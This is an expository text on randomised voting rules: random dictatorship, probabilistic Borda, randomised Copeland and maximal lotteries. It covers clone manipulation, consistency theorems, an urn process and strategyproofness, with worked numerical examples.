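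When preferences are single-peaked, an alternative's winning probability is the share of voters who prefer it to the next higher alternative, minus the share who prefer the next lower alternative to it. If 30 percent prefer a low budget to a medium one and 75 percent prefer a medium budget to a high one, medium wins with probability 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45, low with 0.30 and high with 0.25. These probabilities equal the shares of voters who rank each budget first, so here the pairwise votes are enough to calculate the random dictatorship lottery.

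### Why regularity leads to random dictatorship

A rule that has the voters' full rankings can escape the third theorem, but the escape is narrow. Peleg and Pattanaik (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, consider rules that assign a lottery to every set of available alternatives, and impose three conditions:

- The lottery for a set depends only on how the voters rank the members of that set.
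- The rule never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative, meaning one that every voter ranks below some particular other available alternative.
- The rule is regular.

With at least four alternatives, any such rule is a weighted random dictatorship on every set except possibly the full one. Each voter has a fixed probability of being drawn, and the rule elects the drawn voter's favourite. The full set can be an exception because regularity has no larger set to compare it with. If the rule is also anonymous, all voters have the same probability, which gives ordinary random dictatorship.

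Other familiar rules each break at least one condition. The harmonic rule is regular but gives some probability to Pareto-dominated alternatives. Plurality with ties broken by a coin toss never elects Pareto-dominated alternatives, but it is not regular. Probabilistic Borda, recalculated for each set of alternatives, satisfies only the first condition.

Later work reached similar conclusions from different assumptions. Nandeibam (2002) replaced the Pareto condition with citizens' sovereignty and monotonicity, and obtained a weak form of random dictatorship. *Distribution of Coalitional Power in Randomized Multi-Valued Social Choice* lets the lottery select a set of tied alternatives and finds that groups of voters still have additive weights that measure their power to decide.

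Under these theorems, an anonymous rule that meets all three conditions must use first-choice shares on nearly every set. Those shares don't necessarily measure how good an alternative is. Such a rule also doesn't keep ratios constant, as the change from 2:2 to 3:2 on the five ballots showed.

### Clones

Adding a near-copy of an existing alternative is an especially easy way to change the ballot. In 1987, the economist Nicolaus Tideman defined a set of alternatives as *clones* if no voter ranks an outside alternative between any two of them. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tideman recalled winning a grade-school election after nominating an opponent's best friend.

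That trick works under plurality because similar candidates split the vote. Berker and colleagues cite Oregon's 1934 election for governor, in which Peter Zimmerman ran as an independent after narrowly losing the Republican primary to Joe Dunne. Zimmerman received 95,519 votes and Dunne 86,923, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677.

Under random dictatorship, the split would not have hurt the two Republicans' combined chances. One of them would have won with probability 0.61, and Martin with probability 0.39. But the individual probabilities would have been misleading measures of quality. Martin's 0.39 exceeds Zimmerman's 0.32 and Dunne's 0.29, yet Dunne would have had 0.61 if Zimmerman had stayed out and all of Zimmerman's votes had gone to Dunne.

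Under probabilistic Borda, adding a clone of an alternative can raise the probability that one of the two wins. Suppose that three voters prefer a to b and two prefer b to a, so that b wins with probability 0.4 under both random dictatorship and probabilistic Borda. If b′ is added and every voter ranks it just below b, three ballots become a, b, b′ and two become b, b′, a. This is Brandt's example of a Condorcet loser with b′ in place of c. The Borda scores are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for b′, so b or b′ wins with probability 9/15 = 0.6. Under random dictatorship that probability stays at 0.4, because nobody ranks b′ first.

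The pairwise version of the Borda draw shows where the extra probability comes from. The official draws one of three pairs. In two of them, a faces b or b′, and a's opponent wins with probability 0.4. In the third, b faces b′, so one of them is certain to win. Adding b′, which everyone considers worse than b, also makes b look better by raising its own probability from 6/15 to 7/15, which puts it ahead of a.

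Each further copy adds pairs that the camp can't lose. If there are k versions of b, including the original, and a share q of voters prefer them to a, the camp wins with probability 1 − 2(1−q)/(k+1).

| Versions of b on the ballot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Borda, 40% of voters prefer b to a | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Probabilistic Borda, no voter prefers b to a | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
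| Random dictatorship, 40% prefer b to a | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Heckelman warned that probabilistic Borda encourages people to introduce new alternatives strategically. In the second row, nine versions of a proposal that every voter ranks below a would between them win with probability 0.80. If a's supporters responded with copies of their own, the two sides' chances would move closer to even. With 60 percent of voters on a's side, the a camp would win with probability 0.55 if each side had ten versions, compared with 0.60 if each had one.

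How easily people can exploit this depends on how hard it is to add an alternative. A political candidate needs to run a campaign, but Berker and colleagues point out that anyone can submit a near-duplicate of a draft text. They also mention public rankings of language models, where a developer can enter a second version with slightly different fine-tuning. Randomised Copeland offers little protection. In the five-voter example, b has no chance against a alone, but adding its copy b′ gives b a probability of 1/3 because b beats b′.

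A randomised rule is *cloning-consistent* if adding variants of one alternative never changes the probability of another. Random dictatorship and maximal lotteries both satisfy this condition. Brandt also describes a stronger condition, *composition-consistency*, under which clones must divide their joint probability in the same proportions as if they were the only alternatives. Random dictatorship fails this stronger condition. If the three voters who prefer a had ranked b′ above b, b would still win with probability 0.4 and b′ with probability 0, although three of the five voters would prefer b′ to b. Those three voters don't affect how the probability is divided between b and b′, because neither is their first choice.

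Cloning-consistency also conflicts with Luce's axiom. Suppose a has a score of 3, b has a score of 2, and someone adds a perfect copy of b, which must also score 2. Under Luce's axiom the probabilities become 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The ratio of a to b is still 3:2, as it should be if the scores measure quality, since copying b doesn't make it worse. But a's chance of winning has fallen from 0.60 to 0.43, which is unfair to its supporters. A cloning-consistent rule that treats the copies equally would give a 0.6 and each copy 0.2, which makes a look three times as good as b. A group should therefore prefer the first lottery if it wants a measure of quality and the second if it wants a fair draw.

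Candidates can also change the list by withdrawing. Berker and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Dutta and co-authors that if a deterministic rule always elects a unanimous favourite and is not a dictatorship, some candidate can benefit by withdrawing when everyone else runs. Under a regular rule, a candidate whose first choice is to win never benefits from withdrawing. None of the others loses probability when the candidate leaves, so withdrawing only divides the candidate's own chances among people the candidate likes less.

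## Maximal lotteries: probabilities that come from a game

Random dictatorship gives clones no advantage, but it ignores everything voters rank below first place. Probabilistic Borda uses the whole ranking, but people can exploit it by adding clones to the ballot. *Maximal lotteries* use every pairwise vote and still give clones no advantage. Their probabilities come from solving a game whose payoffs are the majority margins, not from dividing scores by a total.

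The French mathematician Germain Kreweras first considered maximal lotteries in 1965. Peter Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984 and studied them in more detail. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) list economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists who have rediscovered them since.

### The margin matrix and the game

The *majority-margin matrix* has a row and a column for each alternative. The entry M(x, y), in row x and column y, is the majority margin of x over y. This is the matrix for the five-voter profile, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

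| Margin of | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| alternative a | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| alternative b | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| alternative c | 1 | −3 | 0 |

In the game, two players each secretly name an alternative. If the first names x and the second names y, the first gains M(x, y) points and the second loses the same number. For example, naming b against c gains 3 points, and naming b against a loses 1. The voters' ballots set these payoffs, but the voters don't play. The players could be two parties that each nominate a candidate and want the largest possible majority. Rivest and Shen use the game in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory* to define when one voting system is better than another.

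In a cycle, a player who always names the same alternative will lose to an opponent who notices, so choosing at random is better. If a player uses the lottery p, the average payoff against an opponent who names y is the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all alternatives x. The lottery p is *maximal* if this sum is at least 0 for every y. Then no other lottery can beat p on average either, because playing a lottery means naming alternatives with certain probabilities.

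In Zeckhauser's club, the musical beats football and ballet head-to-head but loses a direct vote against a coin toss between them. The game instead averages the results of votes held after the coin lands, and the musical wins by 51 to 50 either way. The maximal lottery therefore gives the musical probability 1, even though 100 of the 101 members would prefer the coin toss.

### Existence, uniqueness and computation

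A maximal lottery always exists, even when there is no Condorcet winner. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. By this theorem, every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has a value v such that the first player can guarantee an average of at least v, and the second can prevent the first from averaging more. Here both players have the same options and face the same payoffs, so v must be 0. If either player had a lottery that guaranteed an average gain, the other could use it too, and they can't both gain. Some lottery therefore guarantees an average of at least 0, which makes it maximal by definition.

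There can be more than one maximal lottery. If Ann prefers a to b and Ben prefers b to a, the margin is 0 and every lottery is maximal. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton proved in 1997 that there is exactly one when the number of voters is odd and their rankings have no ties. Brandl and Brandt point out that adding one voter to an even electorate, with any such ranking, therefore leaves only one maximal lottery. With an odd number of voters, the maximal lottery also never splits the probability between exactly two alternatives, because one would beat the other and so would beat the lottery on average.

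A computer can find a maximal lottery by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. With ten alternatives, there are ten unknown probabilities and ten inequalities, one for each alternative the opponent might name. The probabilities must also be nonnegative and add to 1.

### Solving a three-way cycle

Three alternatives can be solved by hand. Suppose that a beats b by x votes, b beats c by y votes and c beats a by z votes. The inequalities are:

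- Against a: z × p(c) ≥ x × p(b)
- Against b: x × p(a) ≥ y × p(c)
- Against c: y × p(b) ≥ z × p(a)

Combining the first two gives p(a) ≥ (y/z) × p(b), while the last gives p(a) ≤ (y/z) × p(b). All three must therefore hold with equality, so the probabilities of a, b and c are proportional to y, z and x:

p(a) = y/(x+y+z), p(b) = z/(x+y+z), p(c) = x/(x+y+z).

In the five-voter profile, x = 1, y = 3 and z = 1, so a wins with probability 3/5, while b and c each win with probability 1/5.

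Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin of the one contest it is not in. Alternative a gets 3/5 because b beats c by three votes, although a wins and loses by only one. If a player named all three equally often, the opponent could profit by always naming b, which gains 3 points against c and loses only 1 against a. To prevent this, the player must name a three times as often as c. Although b has the largest victory and the highest Borda score, it gets the same probability as c.

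The lottery depends only on the ratios between the margins. Suppose 1,000 voters with the ranking abc and 1,000 with the ranking cba join the five. The new voters cancel each other out, so the margins stay at 1, 3 and 1, and alternative a still gets 3/5. Every head-to-head vote is now almost tied, and probabilistic Borda gives each alternative very nearly 1/3.

The probabilities also depend on how one turns majorities into payoffs. Kreweras counted every victory as 1, whatever its size. Fishburn allowed any function that gives opposite payoffs for opposite margins. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, observe that people often ignore the differences between these versions, but those differences are large on the five ballots.

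| Payoff for winning a contest | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever the margin | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| The margin | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| The cube of the margin | 0.931 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The formula also works with more than three alternatives if the others lose to all three in the cycle. Suppose that 375 of 900 voters rank the alternatives abcd, 300 rank them cabd and 225 rank them dbca. Alternative a beats b by 450 votes, b beats c by 300 and c beats a by 150, so a, b and c get probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Alternative d loses every contest and gets 0. Random dictatorship would give d a probability of 1/4 and b 0, because a quarter of the voters rank d first and nobody ranks b first.

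### When more support lowers a probability

Suppose two more voters join the original five, one with the ranking bac and the other with cab. These rankings are opposites, so the margins stay the same and a still has a probability of 3/5. Then the voter with the ranking bac moves a to the top. The margin of a over b grows from 1 to 3, while the other two margins stay at 3 and 1. The lottery changes to 3/7 for a, 1/7 for b and 3/7 for c.

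| Probability of a | Before a moves to the top | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| Probabilistic Borda | 1/3 | 8/21 |
| Randomised Copeland | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Maximal lottery | 3/5 | 3/7 |

Only the maximal lottery lowers alternative a's probability when a gains support. The probabilities of a and b stay in a 3:1 ratio, but c's probability rises to equal a's, even though no voter has moved c. A voter whose true ranking is abc would do better by reporting bac, so the rule is not strategyproof.

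An even simpler test is to reverse every ballot, so that the five voters list the alternatives from worst to best. Then b beats a by 1, c beats b by 3 and a beats c by 1. Each contest has the same margin as before but a different winner, so the formula again gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Probabilistic Borda, as one would expect, exchanges the probabilities of b and c. Reversing the ballots leaves the maximal lottery unchanged in any three-way cycle, so a higher probability within such a cycle can't mean a better alternative.

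### Narrow winners get everything

A player who names a Condorcet winner never loses, and any lottery that sometimes names something else loses to that player on average. The maximal lottery therefore gives a Condorcet winner probability 1, even if it wins every contest by 51 votes to 50. In a large electorate that shares Plackett–Luce strengths, the probabilities don't reflect the size of the gap in strength. The strongest of three alternatives almost certainly gets probability 1 whether the strengths are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 or 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

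A single voter can also change the probabilities greatly. Suppose there are 1,001 voters, and a beats b by 301 votes, b beats c by 101 and c beats a by 1. The probabilities are about 0.25 for a, 0.002 for b and 0.75 for c. If one voter who ranks c immediately above a swaps the two, a beats both rivals and wins with probability 1.

Condorcet winners seem to be common. Brandl and colleagues cite a 2011 review of 37 empirical studies, in which Gehrlein and Lepelley concluded that majority cycles are probably not widespread. They also cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig with 15 voters and a spatial model of preferences that political scientists often use. A Condorcet winner existed in 98 percent of cases with three alternatives and in 59 percent with fifty.

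This appeals to a group that has to elect someone, because the rule uses chance only when the majority's preferences are cyclic or tied, while random dictatorship uses it in almost every election. But Zhao and colleagues wanted probabilities because they are more informative than the name of a winner. In most elections, a maximal lottery would give one alternative a probability of 1 and all the others 0, so the deciders would not learn whether the runner-up came close.

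### The case for the rule

The main argument for maximal lotteries is that they behave consistently when electorates merge and when somebody adds clones. *Population-consistency* requires that if two electorates would each choose a lottery, they also choose it when they vote together. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because margins add up, so if nothing beats a lottery on average in either electorate, nothing beats it on average in the combined one. They also satisfy *composition-consistency*, the stronger of the two conditions on clones.

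Brandl and colleagues prove that, under mild technical assumptions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both conditions. Cubing the margins violates population-consistency when there are four or more alternatives, so the theorem gives a reason to prefer the plain margins in Fishburn's family. Deterministic rules can't satisfy both conditions, even if they are allowed to return several tied winners.

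A second version of the theorem replaces composition-consistency with the weaker cloning-consistency and requires a Condorcet winner to get probability 1. Borda's method satisfies population-consistency, which concerns merged electorates, but can reject a Condorcet winner. In 1978, Young and Levenglick proved that no deterministic rule can satisfy both population-consistency and Condorcet's principle, but rules that use lotteries can.

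The original proof used fractions of voters. In 2026, Brandl and Brandt extended the theorem to electorates with a definite number of voters and weakened some of the assumptions. The extended theorem still requires an unlimited supply of possible alternatives. If the supply is finite, other rules can also satisfy the conditions, but the lotteries they return must be approximately maximal.

One of the technical assumptions, *faithfulness*, shows how little the theorem has to do with quality. It requires that the rule not choose y for certain when a single voter prefers x to y. Without it, a rule that reverses every ballot and then finds a maximal lottery would satisfy all the other assumptions, including both consistency conditions. No other basic assumption treats a higher place in a ranking as a sign of preference. The theorem is therefore a strong argument that the rule responds coherently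 to changes in the electorate and the ballot, but it doesn't show that probabilities increase with merit.

A different argument starts from Arrow's 1951 theorem about methods that turn voters' rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required that the group prefer x to y whenever every voter does, and that the group's comparison of x and y depend only on how the voters compare those two. With three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) applies versions of these conditions to lotteries and allows preferences between lotteries to be cyclic.

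With at least five alternatives and a sufficiently varied range of possible preferences, they prove that only one method satisfies the conditions and treats all voters equally. Under this method, the group prefers lottery p to lottery q if a randomly drawn voter is more likely to prefer an outcome drawn from p to one drawn from q than the reverse. The maximal lotteries are those to which the group prefers no other lottery.

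The theorem also requires each voter to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome, no matter how much better it is. A voter who ranks the alternatives abcd must be indifferent between c for certain and a coin toss between a and d, even if d would be a disaster. Zeckhauser's football fans don't meet this requirement, because they prefer a coin toss between football and ballet to the musical. There is some evidence that people do compare gambles this way, including an extensive experiment by Butler and Pogrebna (2018) that Brandl and Brandt cite. But a method that excludes strength of preference can't measure how much better one alternative is than another for a group.

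Even one voter's comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose again that a voter ranks the alternatives abcd. Getting c for certain beats a first lottery, with probability 2/5 for a and 3/5 for d, because c is better than its outcome three-fifths of the time. The first lottery beats a second, with probability 3/5 for b and 2/5 for d, because its outcome is better with probability 0.40 and worse with probability 0.36. But the second lottery beats c, because it gives b three-fifths of the time. A quality score can't represent these preferences, because if c scored higher than the first lottery, and the first higher than the second, c would also have to score higher than the second.

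Maximal lotteries also ensure that no voter is better off staying at home, if voters compare lotteries in this way (Brandt 2026, *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility*). A deterministic rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one can't guarantee this when there are at least four alternatives and at least twelve voters.

### An urn that approaches the lottery

A group can also approximate a maximal lottery without collecting rankings or calculating anything. Brandl and Brandt (2021), in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, describe an urn filled with balls, each labelled with an alternative. In each round:

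1. A randomly chosen voter draws two balls and says which of the two alternatives they prefer.
2. That alternative is the group's decision for the round.
3. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and puts both balls back.

Occasionally, instead of these steps, someone draws one ball and gives it a random label. Without this relabeling, all but one of the alternatives would eventually disappear from the urn for good.

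If the random changes are rare enough and the urn is large enough, its contents stay close to a maximal lottery most of the time, and so do the long-run frequencies of the decisions. The five-voter profile shows why. When the shares of a, b and c are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, a ball labelled b meets one labelled a three times as often as one labelled c. Since b loses to a by one vote and beats c by three, b gains as many balls as it loses on average. The same is true of a and c.

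Relabelling separates this process from probabilistic Borda. If the urn held one ball for each alternative and the labels never changed, each round would be the pairwise draw that gives the Borda lottery. An alternative would then face every rival equally often, whereas with relabelling it faces each rival in proportion to the number of balls that currently carry that rival's label.

The process can work quickly when there is a Condorcet winner. In one simulation with 900 voters and 50 balls, the Condorcet winner had two-thirds of the votes against each rival. The simulation ran for 1,000 rounds, and from round 177 on, the Condorcet winner held at least 90 percent of the balls in all but three. By then, only 160 voters had answered a question. Cycles take longer. Brandl and Brandt used 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds for a symmetric cycle of three alternatives, and 50,000 balls and ten million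 rounds for the 900-voter example with four alternatives. A radio station that chooses songs all day might be able to use the urn this way, but a committee that meets once can't.

### Weights, frequencies or a compromise

The probabilities have an exact meaning as the weights of an optimal strategy, but that meaning applies to the lottery as a whole. In the five-voter profile, a, b and c all break even on average against an opponent drawn from the lottery, so they do equally well in the game, although a has three times the probability of either b or c. A probability of zero is more informative, because no alternative can beat the lottery on average. But an alternative that every voter ranks just below the same favourite also gets zero, however good it is, as it does under random dictatorship.

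The probabilities are also long-run frequencies if a group actually uses the urn. Brandl and Brandt suggest another use, in which the balls are people, the labels are their opinions, and people meet in pairs and try to persuade each other. The lottery then predicts roughly how common each opinion will be. One could test this prediction by observation, but an opinion may be common because it persuades the holders of another common opinion. In the five-voter profile, c would win a direct vote against a by three to two, yet as long as b was around, a would be three times as common as c.

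The remaining possibility is to treat the lottery as a compromise. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates must divide a national budget and have four proposals, A, B, C and D. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10, while D is not part of the cycle and gets no weight. The maximal lottery gives A, B and C weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Averaging the proposed budgets with these weights gives 25 percent to education, 26.7 percent to transport, 30 percent to health and 18.3 percent to the military.

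Here the group adopts the mixture itself, so it makes sense to say that the group prefers the mixture. The claim still needs the assumption about how people compare mixtures, which in a budget means that extra money for a department can't become less useful as the department's share grows. The mixture could also lose a direct vote. In the five-voter profile, if each voter prefers whichever option is more likely to give the better outcome, three of the five prefer c for certain to the maximal lottery. The lottery ties with c only in the expected count, because the two voters who prefer the lottery are more likely to get something better than c from it than the other three are to get something worse.

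Even when a lottery is a good compromise, its weights don't measure the merit of each proposal. Proposal C has two-thirds of the weight because A beats B by a wide margin. If 15 of the 25 delegates who rank A first and B second swapped those two, A would beat B by only 10 votes, and C's weight would fall to one-third even though no delegate had changed their opinion of C.

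## Truthful voting and its price

Maximal lotteries can give voters a reason to lie. In the five-voter profile, a, b and c win with probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If one of the two voters with the ranking bca submits the ranking cab instead, a and c exchange probabilities. The voter benefits because 2/5 of the probability moves from their last choice to their second, while their favourite, b, keeps its 1/5.

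Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, lists several harms that arise when voters lie about their preferences. It becomes harder to identify the alternatives people want. A voting rule's good properties are in doubt, because their proofs assume honest ballots. Voters who have the means to find out how others will vote also gain an unfair advantage. The first harm matters most if the winning probabilities are meant to measure quality, since probabilities computed from false rankings partly reflect the voters' tactics. Random dictatorship, probabilistic Borda and randomised Copeland all remove the incentive to lie, but each sometimes elects an alternative that most people would consider a mistake.

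### Comparing lotteries when only the ranking is known

The voter in the example above clearly gains, but often it is less clear whether a voter does. A voter with the ranking abc might prefer b for certain to an equal chance of each of the three, or the reverse, depending on how strongly the voter prefers a to b and b to c.

*Stochastic dominance* compares two lotteries only when the ranking is enough to settle the matter. For a voter with the ranking abc, lottery p stochastically dominates lottery q if p gives at least as much probability as q to a, and at least as much to a and b together. With more alternatives, the same must hold for the voter's top three, top four and so on. The voter's expected utility shows why this works. If u(x) is the utility of alternative x, the expected utility of p is

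u(c) + (p(a) + p(b)) × (u(b) − u(c)) + p(a) × (u(a) − u(b)).

Both differences in utility are positive, so raising p(a) or p(a) + p(b) helps the voter, however large the differences are. If either quantity is lower under p than under q, a voter whose corresponding difference is large enough will prefer q.

A rule is *strategyproof* if an honest ballot gives the voter a lottery that stochastically dominates every lottery they could get with a different ballot, whatever the other voters do. No voter can then raise their expected utility by lying, whatever their utilities are.

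Deterministic rules almost never meet this standard. Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof deterministic rule is a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one fixed voter. Borda, for example, fails. If three voters have the ranking abc and two have bca, the scores of a, b and c are 6, 7 and 2, so b wins. If one of the first three voters submits acb instead, b's score falls to 6, and a coin toss to break the tie gives that voter's favourite, a, an even chance.

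### Why proportional positional rules reward honesty

Under probabilistic Borda, the same false ballot changes the lottery from (6/15, 7/15, 2/15) to (6/15, 6/15, 3/15). It moves 1/15 of the probability from the voter's second choice to their last and leaves their first choice's chance unchanged.

The same is true of every proportional rule whose points do not increase from first place to last. Suppose there are n voters, place j is worth s(j) points, and each ballot's points total S. Each ballot then adds s(j)/(nS) to the winning probability of the alternative in place j. The voter can decide which alternative gets which amount, but can't change the amounts or what the other ballots contribute. For any k, the voter's true top k alternatives can together receive at most the sum of the k largest amounts. An honest ranking reaches this maximum for every k at once, so its lottery stochastically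 dominates those the voter could produce with any other ranking.

Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, reaches the same conclusion from the two-stage draw. Your ballot matters only if the official draws it, and in that case you want the largest probabilities to be on the alternatives you like most. A similar argument applies to randomised Copeland. Once the official has drawn a pair, your vote can only help the alternative you support, so you do best to support the one you prefer.

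### What exponential normalisation gives up

Softmax doesn't keep the amounts fixed. Suppose that five voters have the ranking bca, five have cba and an eleventh has abc. The eleventh voter's favourite, a, has almost no chance, so the contest is effectively between b and c. The table shows the effect of this voter putting b first, using Borda scores at temperature 1.

| Rule | Eleventh ballot | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
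|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | abc (honest) | 0.0000006 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Softmax | bac | 0.0000001 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Probabilistic Borda | abc (honest) | 2/33 | 16/33 | 15/33 |
| Probabilistic Borda | bac | 1/33 | 17/33 | 15/33 |

Under softmax, lying lowers a's chance of winning by one in two million and raises b's by 15 percentage points, at c's expense. Voting truthfully would be better for the voter only if the utility gap between a and b were nearly 300,000 times the gap between b and c. Under probabilistic Borda, the lie moves 1/33 of the winning probability from the voter's first choice to the second.

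Gibbard proved in 1977 that a rule is strategyproof exactly when swapping two neighbouring alternatives in a voter's ranking never lowers the probability of the one that moves up and never changes the probability of a third alternative. Softmax meets the first condition but not the second, since c's probability falls from 0.269 to 0.119 when the eleventh voter swaps a and b.

### Gibbard's theorem and random dictatorship

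Gibbard also showed that every strategyproof randomised rule is a mixture of rules that depend on only one voter's ballot, called *unilaterals*, and rules that can elect only one of two particular alternatives, called *duples*. Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia (2017) decompose the familiar examples this way in *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning*. Randomised Copeland is an even mixture of majority votes, one for each pair of alternatives. A positional rule is a mixture of rules such as "elect the second choice of a randomly drawn voter". Used alone, that rule would give voters a reason to rank their favourite second, but the mixture is strategyproof because first place carries at least as much probability as second.

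If the rule must also be anonymous and neutral, only Barberà's two families and their mixtures remain. Requiring that the rule never elect a Pareto-dominated alternative narrows the choice much further. By the *random dictatorship theorem*, when there are at least three alternatives, a strategyproof rule that meets this requirement must draw a voter with fixed probabilities and elect that voter's favourite.

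The proof is short given Gibbard's mixtures. If the mixture never elects a dominated alternative, neither can any of its parts. This rules out duples, because a duple for x and y must elect one of them even when every voter prefers some third alternative to both. A part that depends only on Ann's ballot must always elect her favourite. If it gave any other alternative a chance, it could elect a dominated alternative when everyone else had the same ranking as Ann. So each part always elects one particular voter's favourite. If the mixture is also anonymous, every voter has the same chance of being drawn.

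Each premise rules something out:

- Without strategyproofness, plurality with a coin toss for ties and maximal lotteries would also qualify, since neither elects dominated alternatives.
- Without the ban on dominated alternatives, probabilistic Borda and randomised Copeland would qualify.
- Without anonymity, some voters could have a greater chance of being drawn than others, and one could have all of it.
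- With only two alternatives, simple majority would qualify.

The result also holds when the lottery picks a set of alternatives instead of a single one. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) shows that if voters judge a set by the utility they expect from it, strategyproof rules again reduce to random dictatorship on the paper's main domain of preferences.

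### What strategyproofness costs

Random dictatorship never elects a dominated alternative, but it gives no chance to a compromise that every voter ranks second. It can also elect an alternative that all but one voter rank last. Lederer notes that, by a 2002 result of Jean-Pierre Benoît, this can happen under every strategyproof rule.

No strategyproof rule can always elect the Condorcet winner either. Suppose three voters have the rankings acb, bca and cab. Alternative c beats each of the others by two votes to one, so a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must elect c for certain. If the first voter submits abc instead, the majorities form a cycle. If alternative a then has some chance of winning, the first voter gains from the lie when a is enough better than c. If a has no chance, b or c must have some, and a voter who ranks that alternative first can gain from a similar lie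 in a similar profile.

Brandt and colleagues show that, with at least three voters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m, where m is the number of alternatives. Randomised Copeland reaches this limit, and with three or more alternatives it is the only anonymous and neutral strategyproof rule that does. It is also the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser. Positional rules fall short because an alternative's probability depends only on its own places on the ballots. In some profiles, one could make any of about half the alternatives the Condorcet winner by reordering the others without moving it. Its probability would stay the same, so the rule would already have to give each of these alternatives the guaranteed probability.

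The table compares guarantees and risks for ten alternatives and 101 voters.

| Rule | Least a Condorcet winner can get | Most a Pareto-dominated alternative can get |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, ignoring the ballots | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilistic Borda | 0.101 | 0.178 |
| Randomised Copeland | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| Even mixture of random dictatorship and randomised Copeland | 0.100 | 0.089 |

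Probabilistic Borda has the same maximum risk as randomised Copeland but only about half the guarantee. The even mixture in the last row has almost the same guarantee as Borda and half the risk. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with m ≥ 4 alternatives and at least five voters, the risk under a strategyproof rule is at least (m−2)/(m−1) times the guarantee, which is eight-ninths for ten alternatives. Only mixtures of random dictatorship and randomised Copeland achieve this minimum while treating voters and alternatives equally.

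Another of their theorems shows that tolerating a very small risk of electing a dominated alternative leaves a group little room to find better strategyproof rules. If a strategyproof rule for m alternatives never gives a dominated one a probability above (1−ε)/m, it uses random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With ten alternatives and a limit of 1 percent, ε is 0.9, so the group would be using random dictatorship at least nine times out of ten.

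These are worst cases, and voters may rarely all agree on the top two of ten candidates. They still matter for whether an alternative's winning probability measures its quality, because quality should be easiest to measure when voters agree.

### Approximating the ordinary rules

Procaccia measures the loss from requiring strategyproofness differently, by how close a strategyproof randomised rule can come to the highest score under an ordinary deterministic rule. The *approximation ratio* is the winner's expected score under the randomised rule divided by the highest score, in the profile where this fraction is smallest.

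For plurality, suppose that 1,100 voters choose among 100 alternatives. One alternative gets 110 first-choice votes and each of the others gets 10. Random dictatorship elects the leader with probability 1/10, so the winner has 20 votes on average, or 18 percent of the leader's total. With m alternatives, this ratio is about 2/(√m + 1) in the worst case. Procaccia proves that no strategyproof rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor as m grows.

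| Scores | Proportional rule or pairwise draw | Limit for any strategyproof rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | on the order of 1/√m | on the order of 1/√m |
| Borda | 1/2 plus a term on the order of 1/m | 1/2 plus a term on the order of 1/√m |
| Copeland | 1/2 plus a term on the order of 1/m | 1/2 plus a term on the order of 1/m |
| Maximin | no useful guarantee | on the order of 1/m |

*Maximin* scores an alternative by the number of voters who support it in its worst head-to-head contest. A single contest can decide this score, and a rule that draws a pair of alternatives or a voter at random will usually miss that contest.

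Borda's higher ratios than plurality's are misleading, because picking an alternative at random, without looking at any ballots, already gives a ratio of exactly 1/2 for Borda. With ten alternatives, probabilistic Borda raises this only to 0.556. The choice of zero also affects the ratio. If every voter gives one point to each alternative except their last choice, the proportional rule's ratio is close to 1. If the aim is instead to minimise last places, the best possible number may be zero, and the ratio no longer makes sense. Procaccia concludes that it is difficult to argue that approximation gets around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

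### Weaker forms of truthfulness

The definition of strategyproofness used so far is demanding, because a rule fails if even one bizarre set of utilities would make a lie worthwhile. *Weak strategyproofness* rules out only lies that would help the voter no matter what their utilities are. A rule can therefore still qualify if a lie gives the voter's favourite a chance of winning but also adds a risk that their worst alternative wins.

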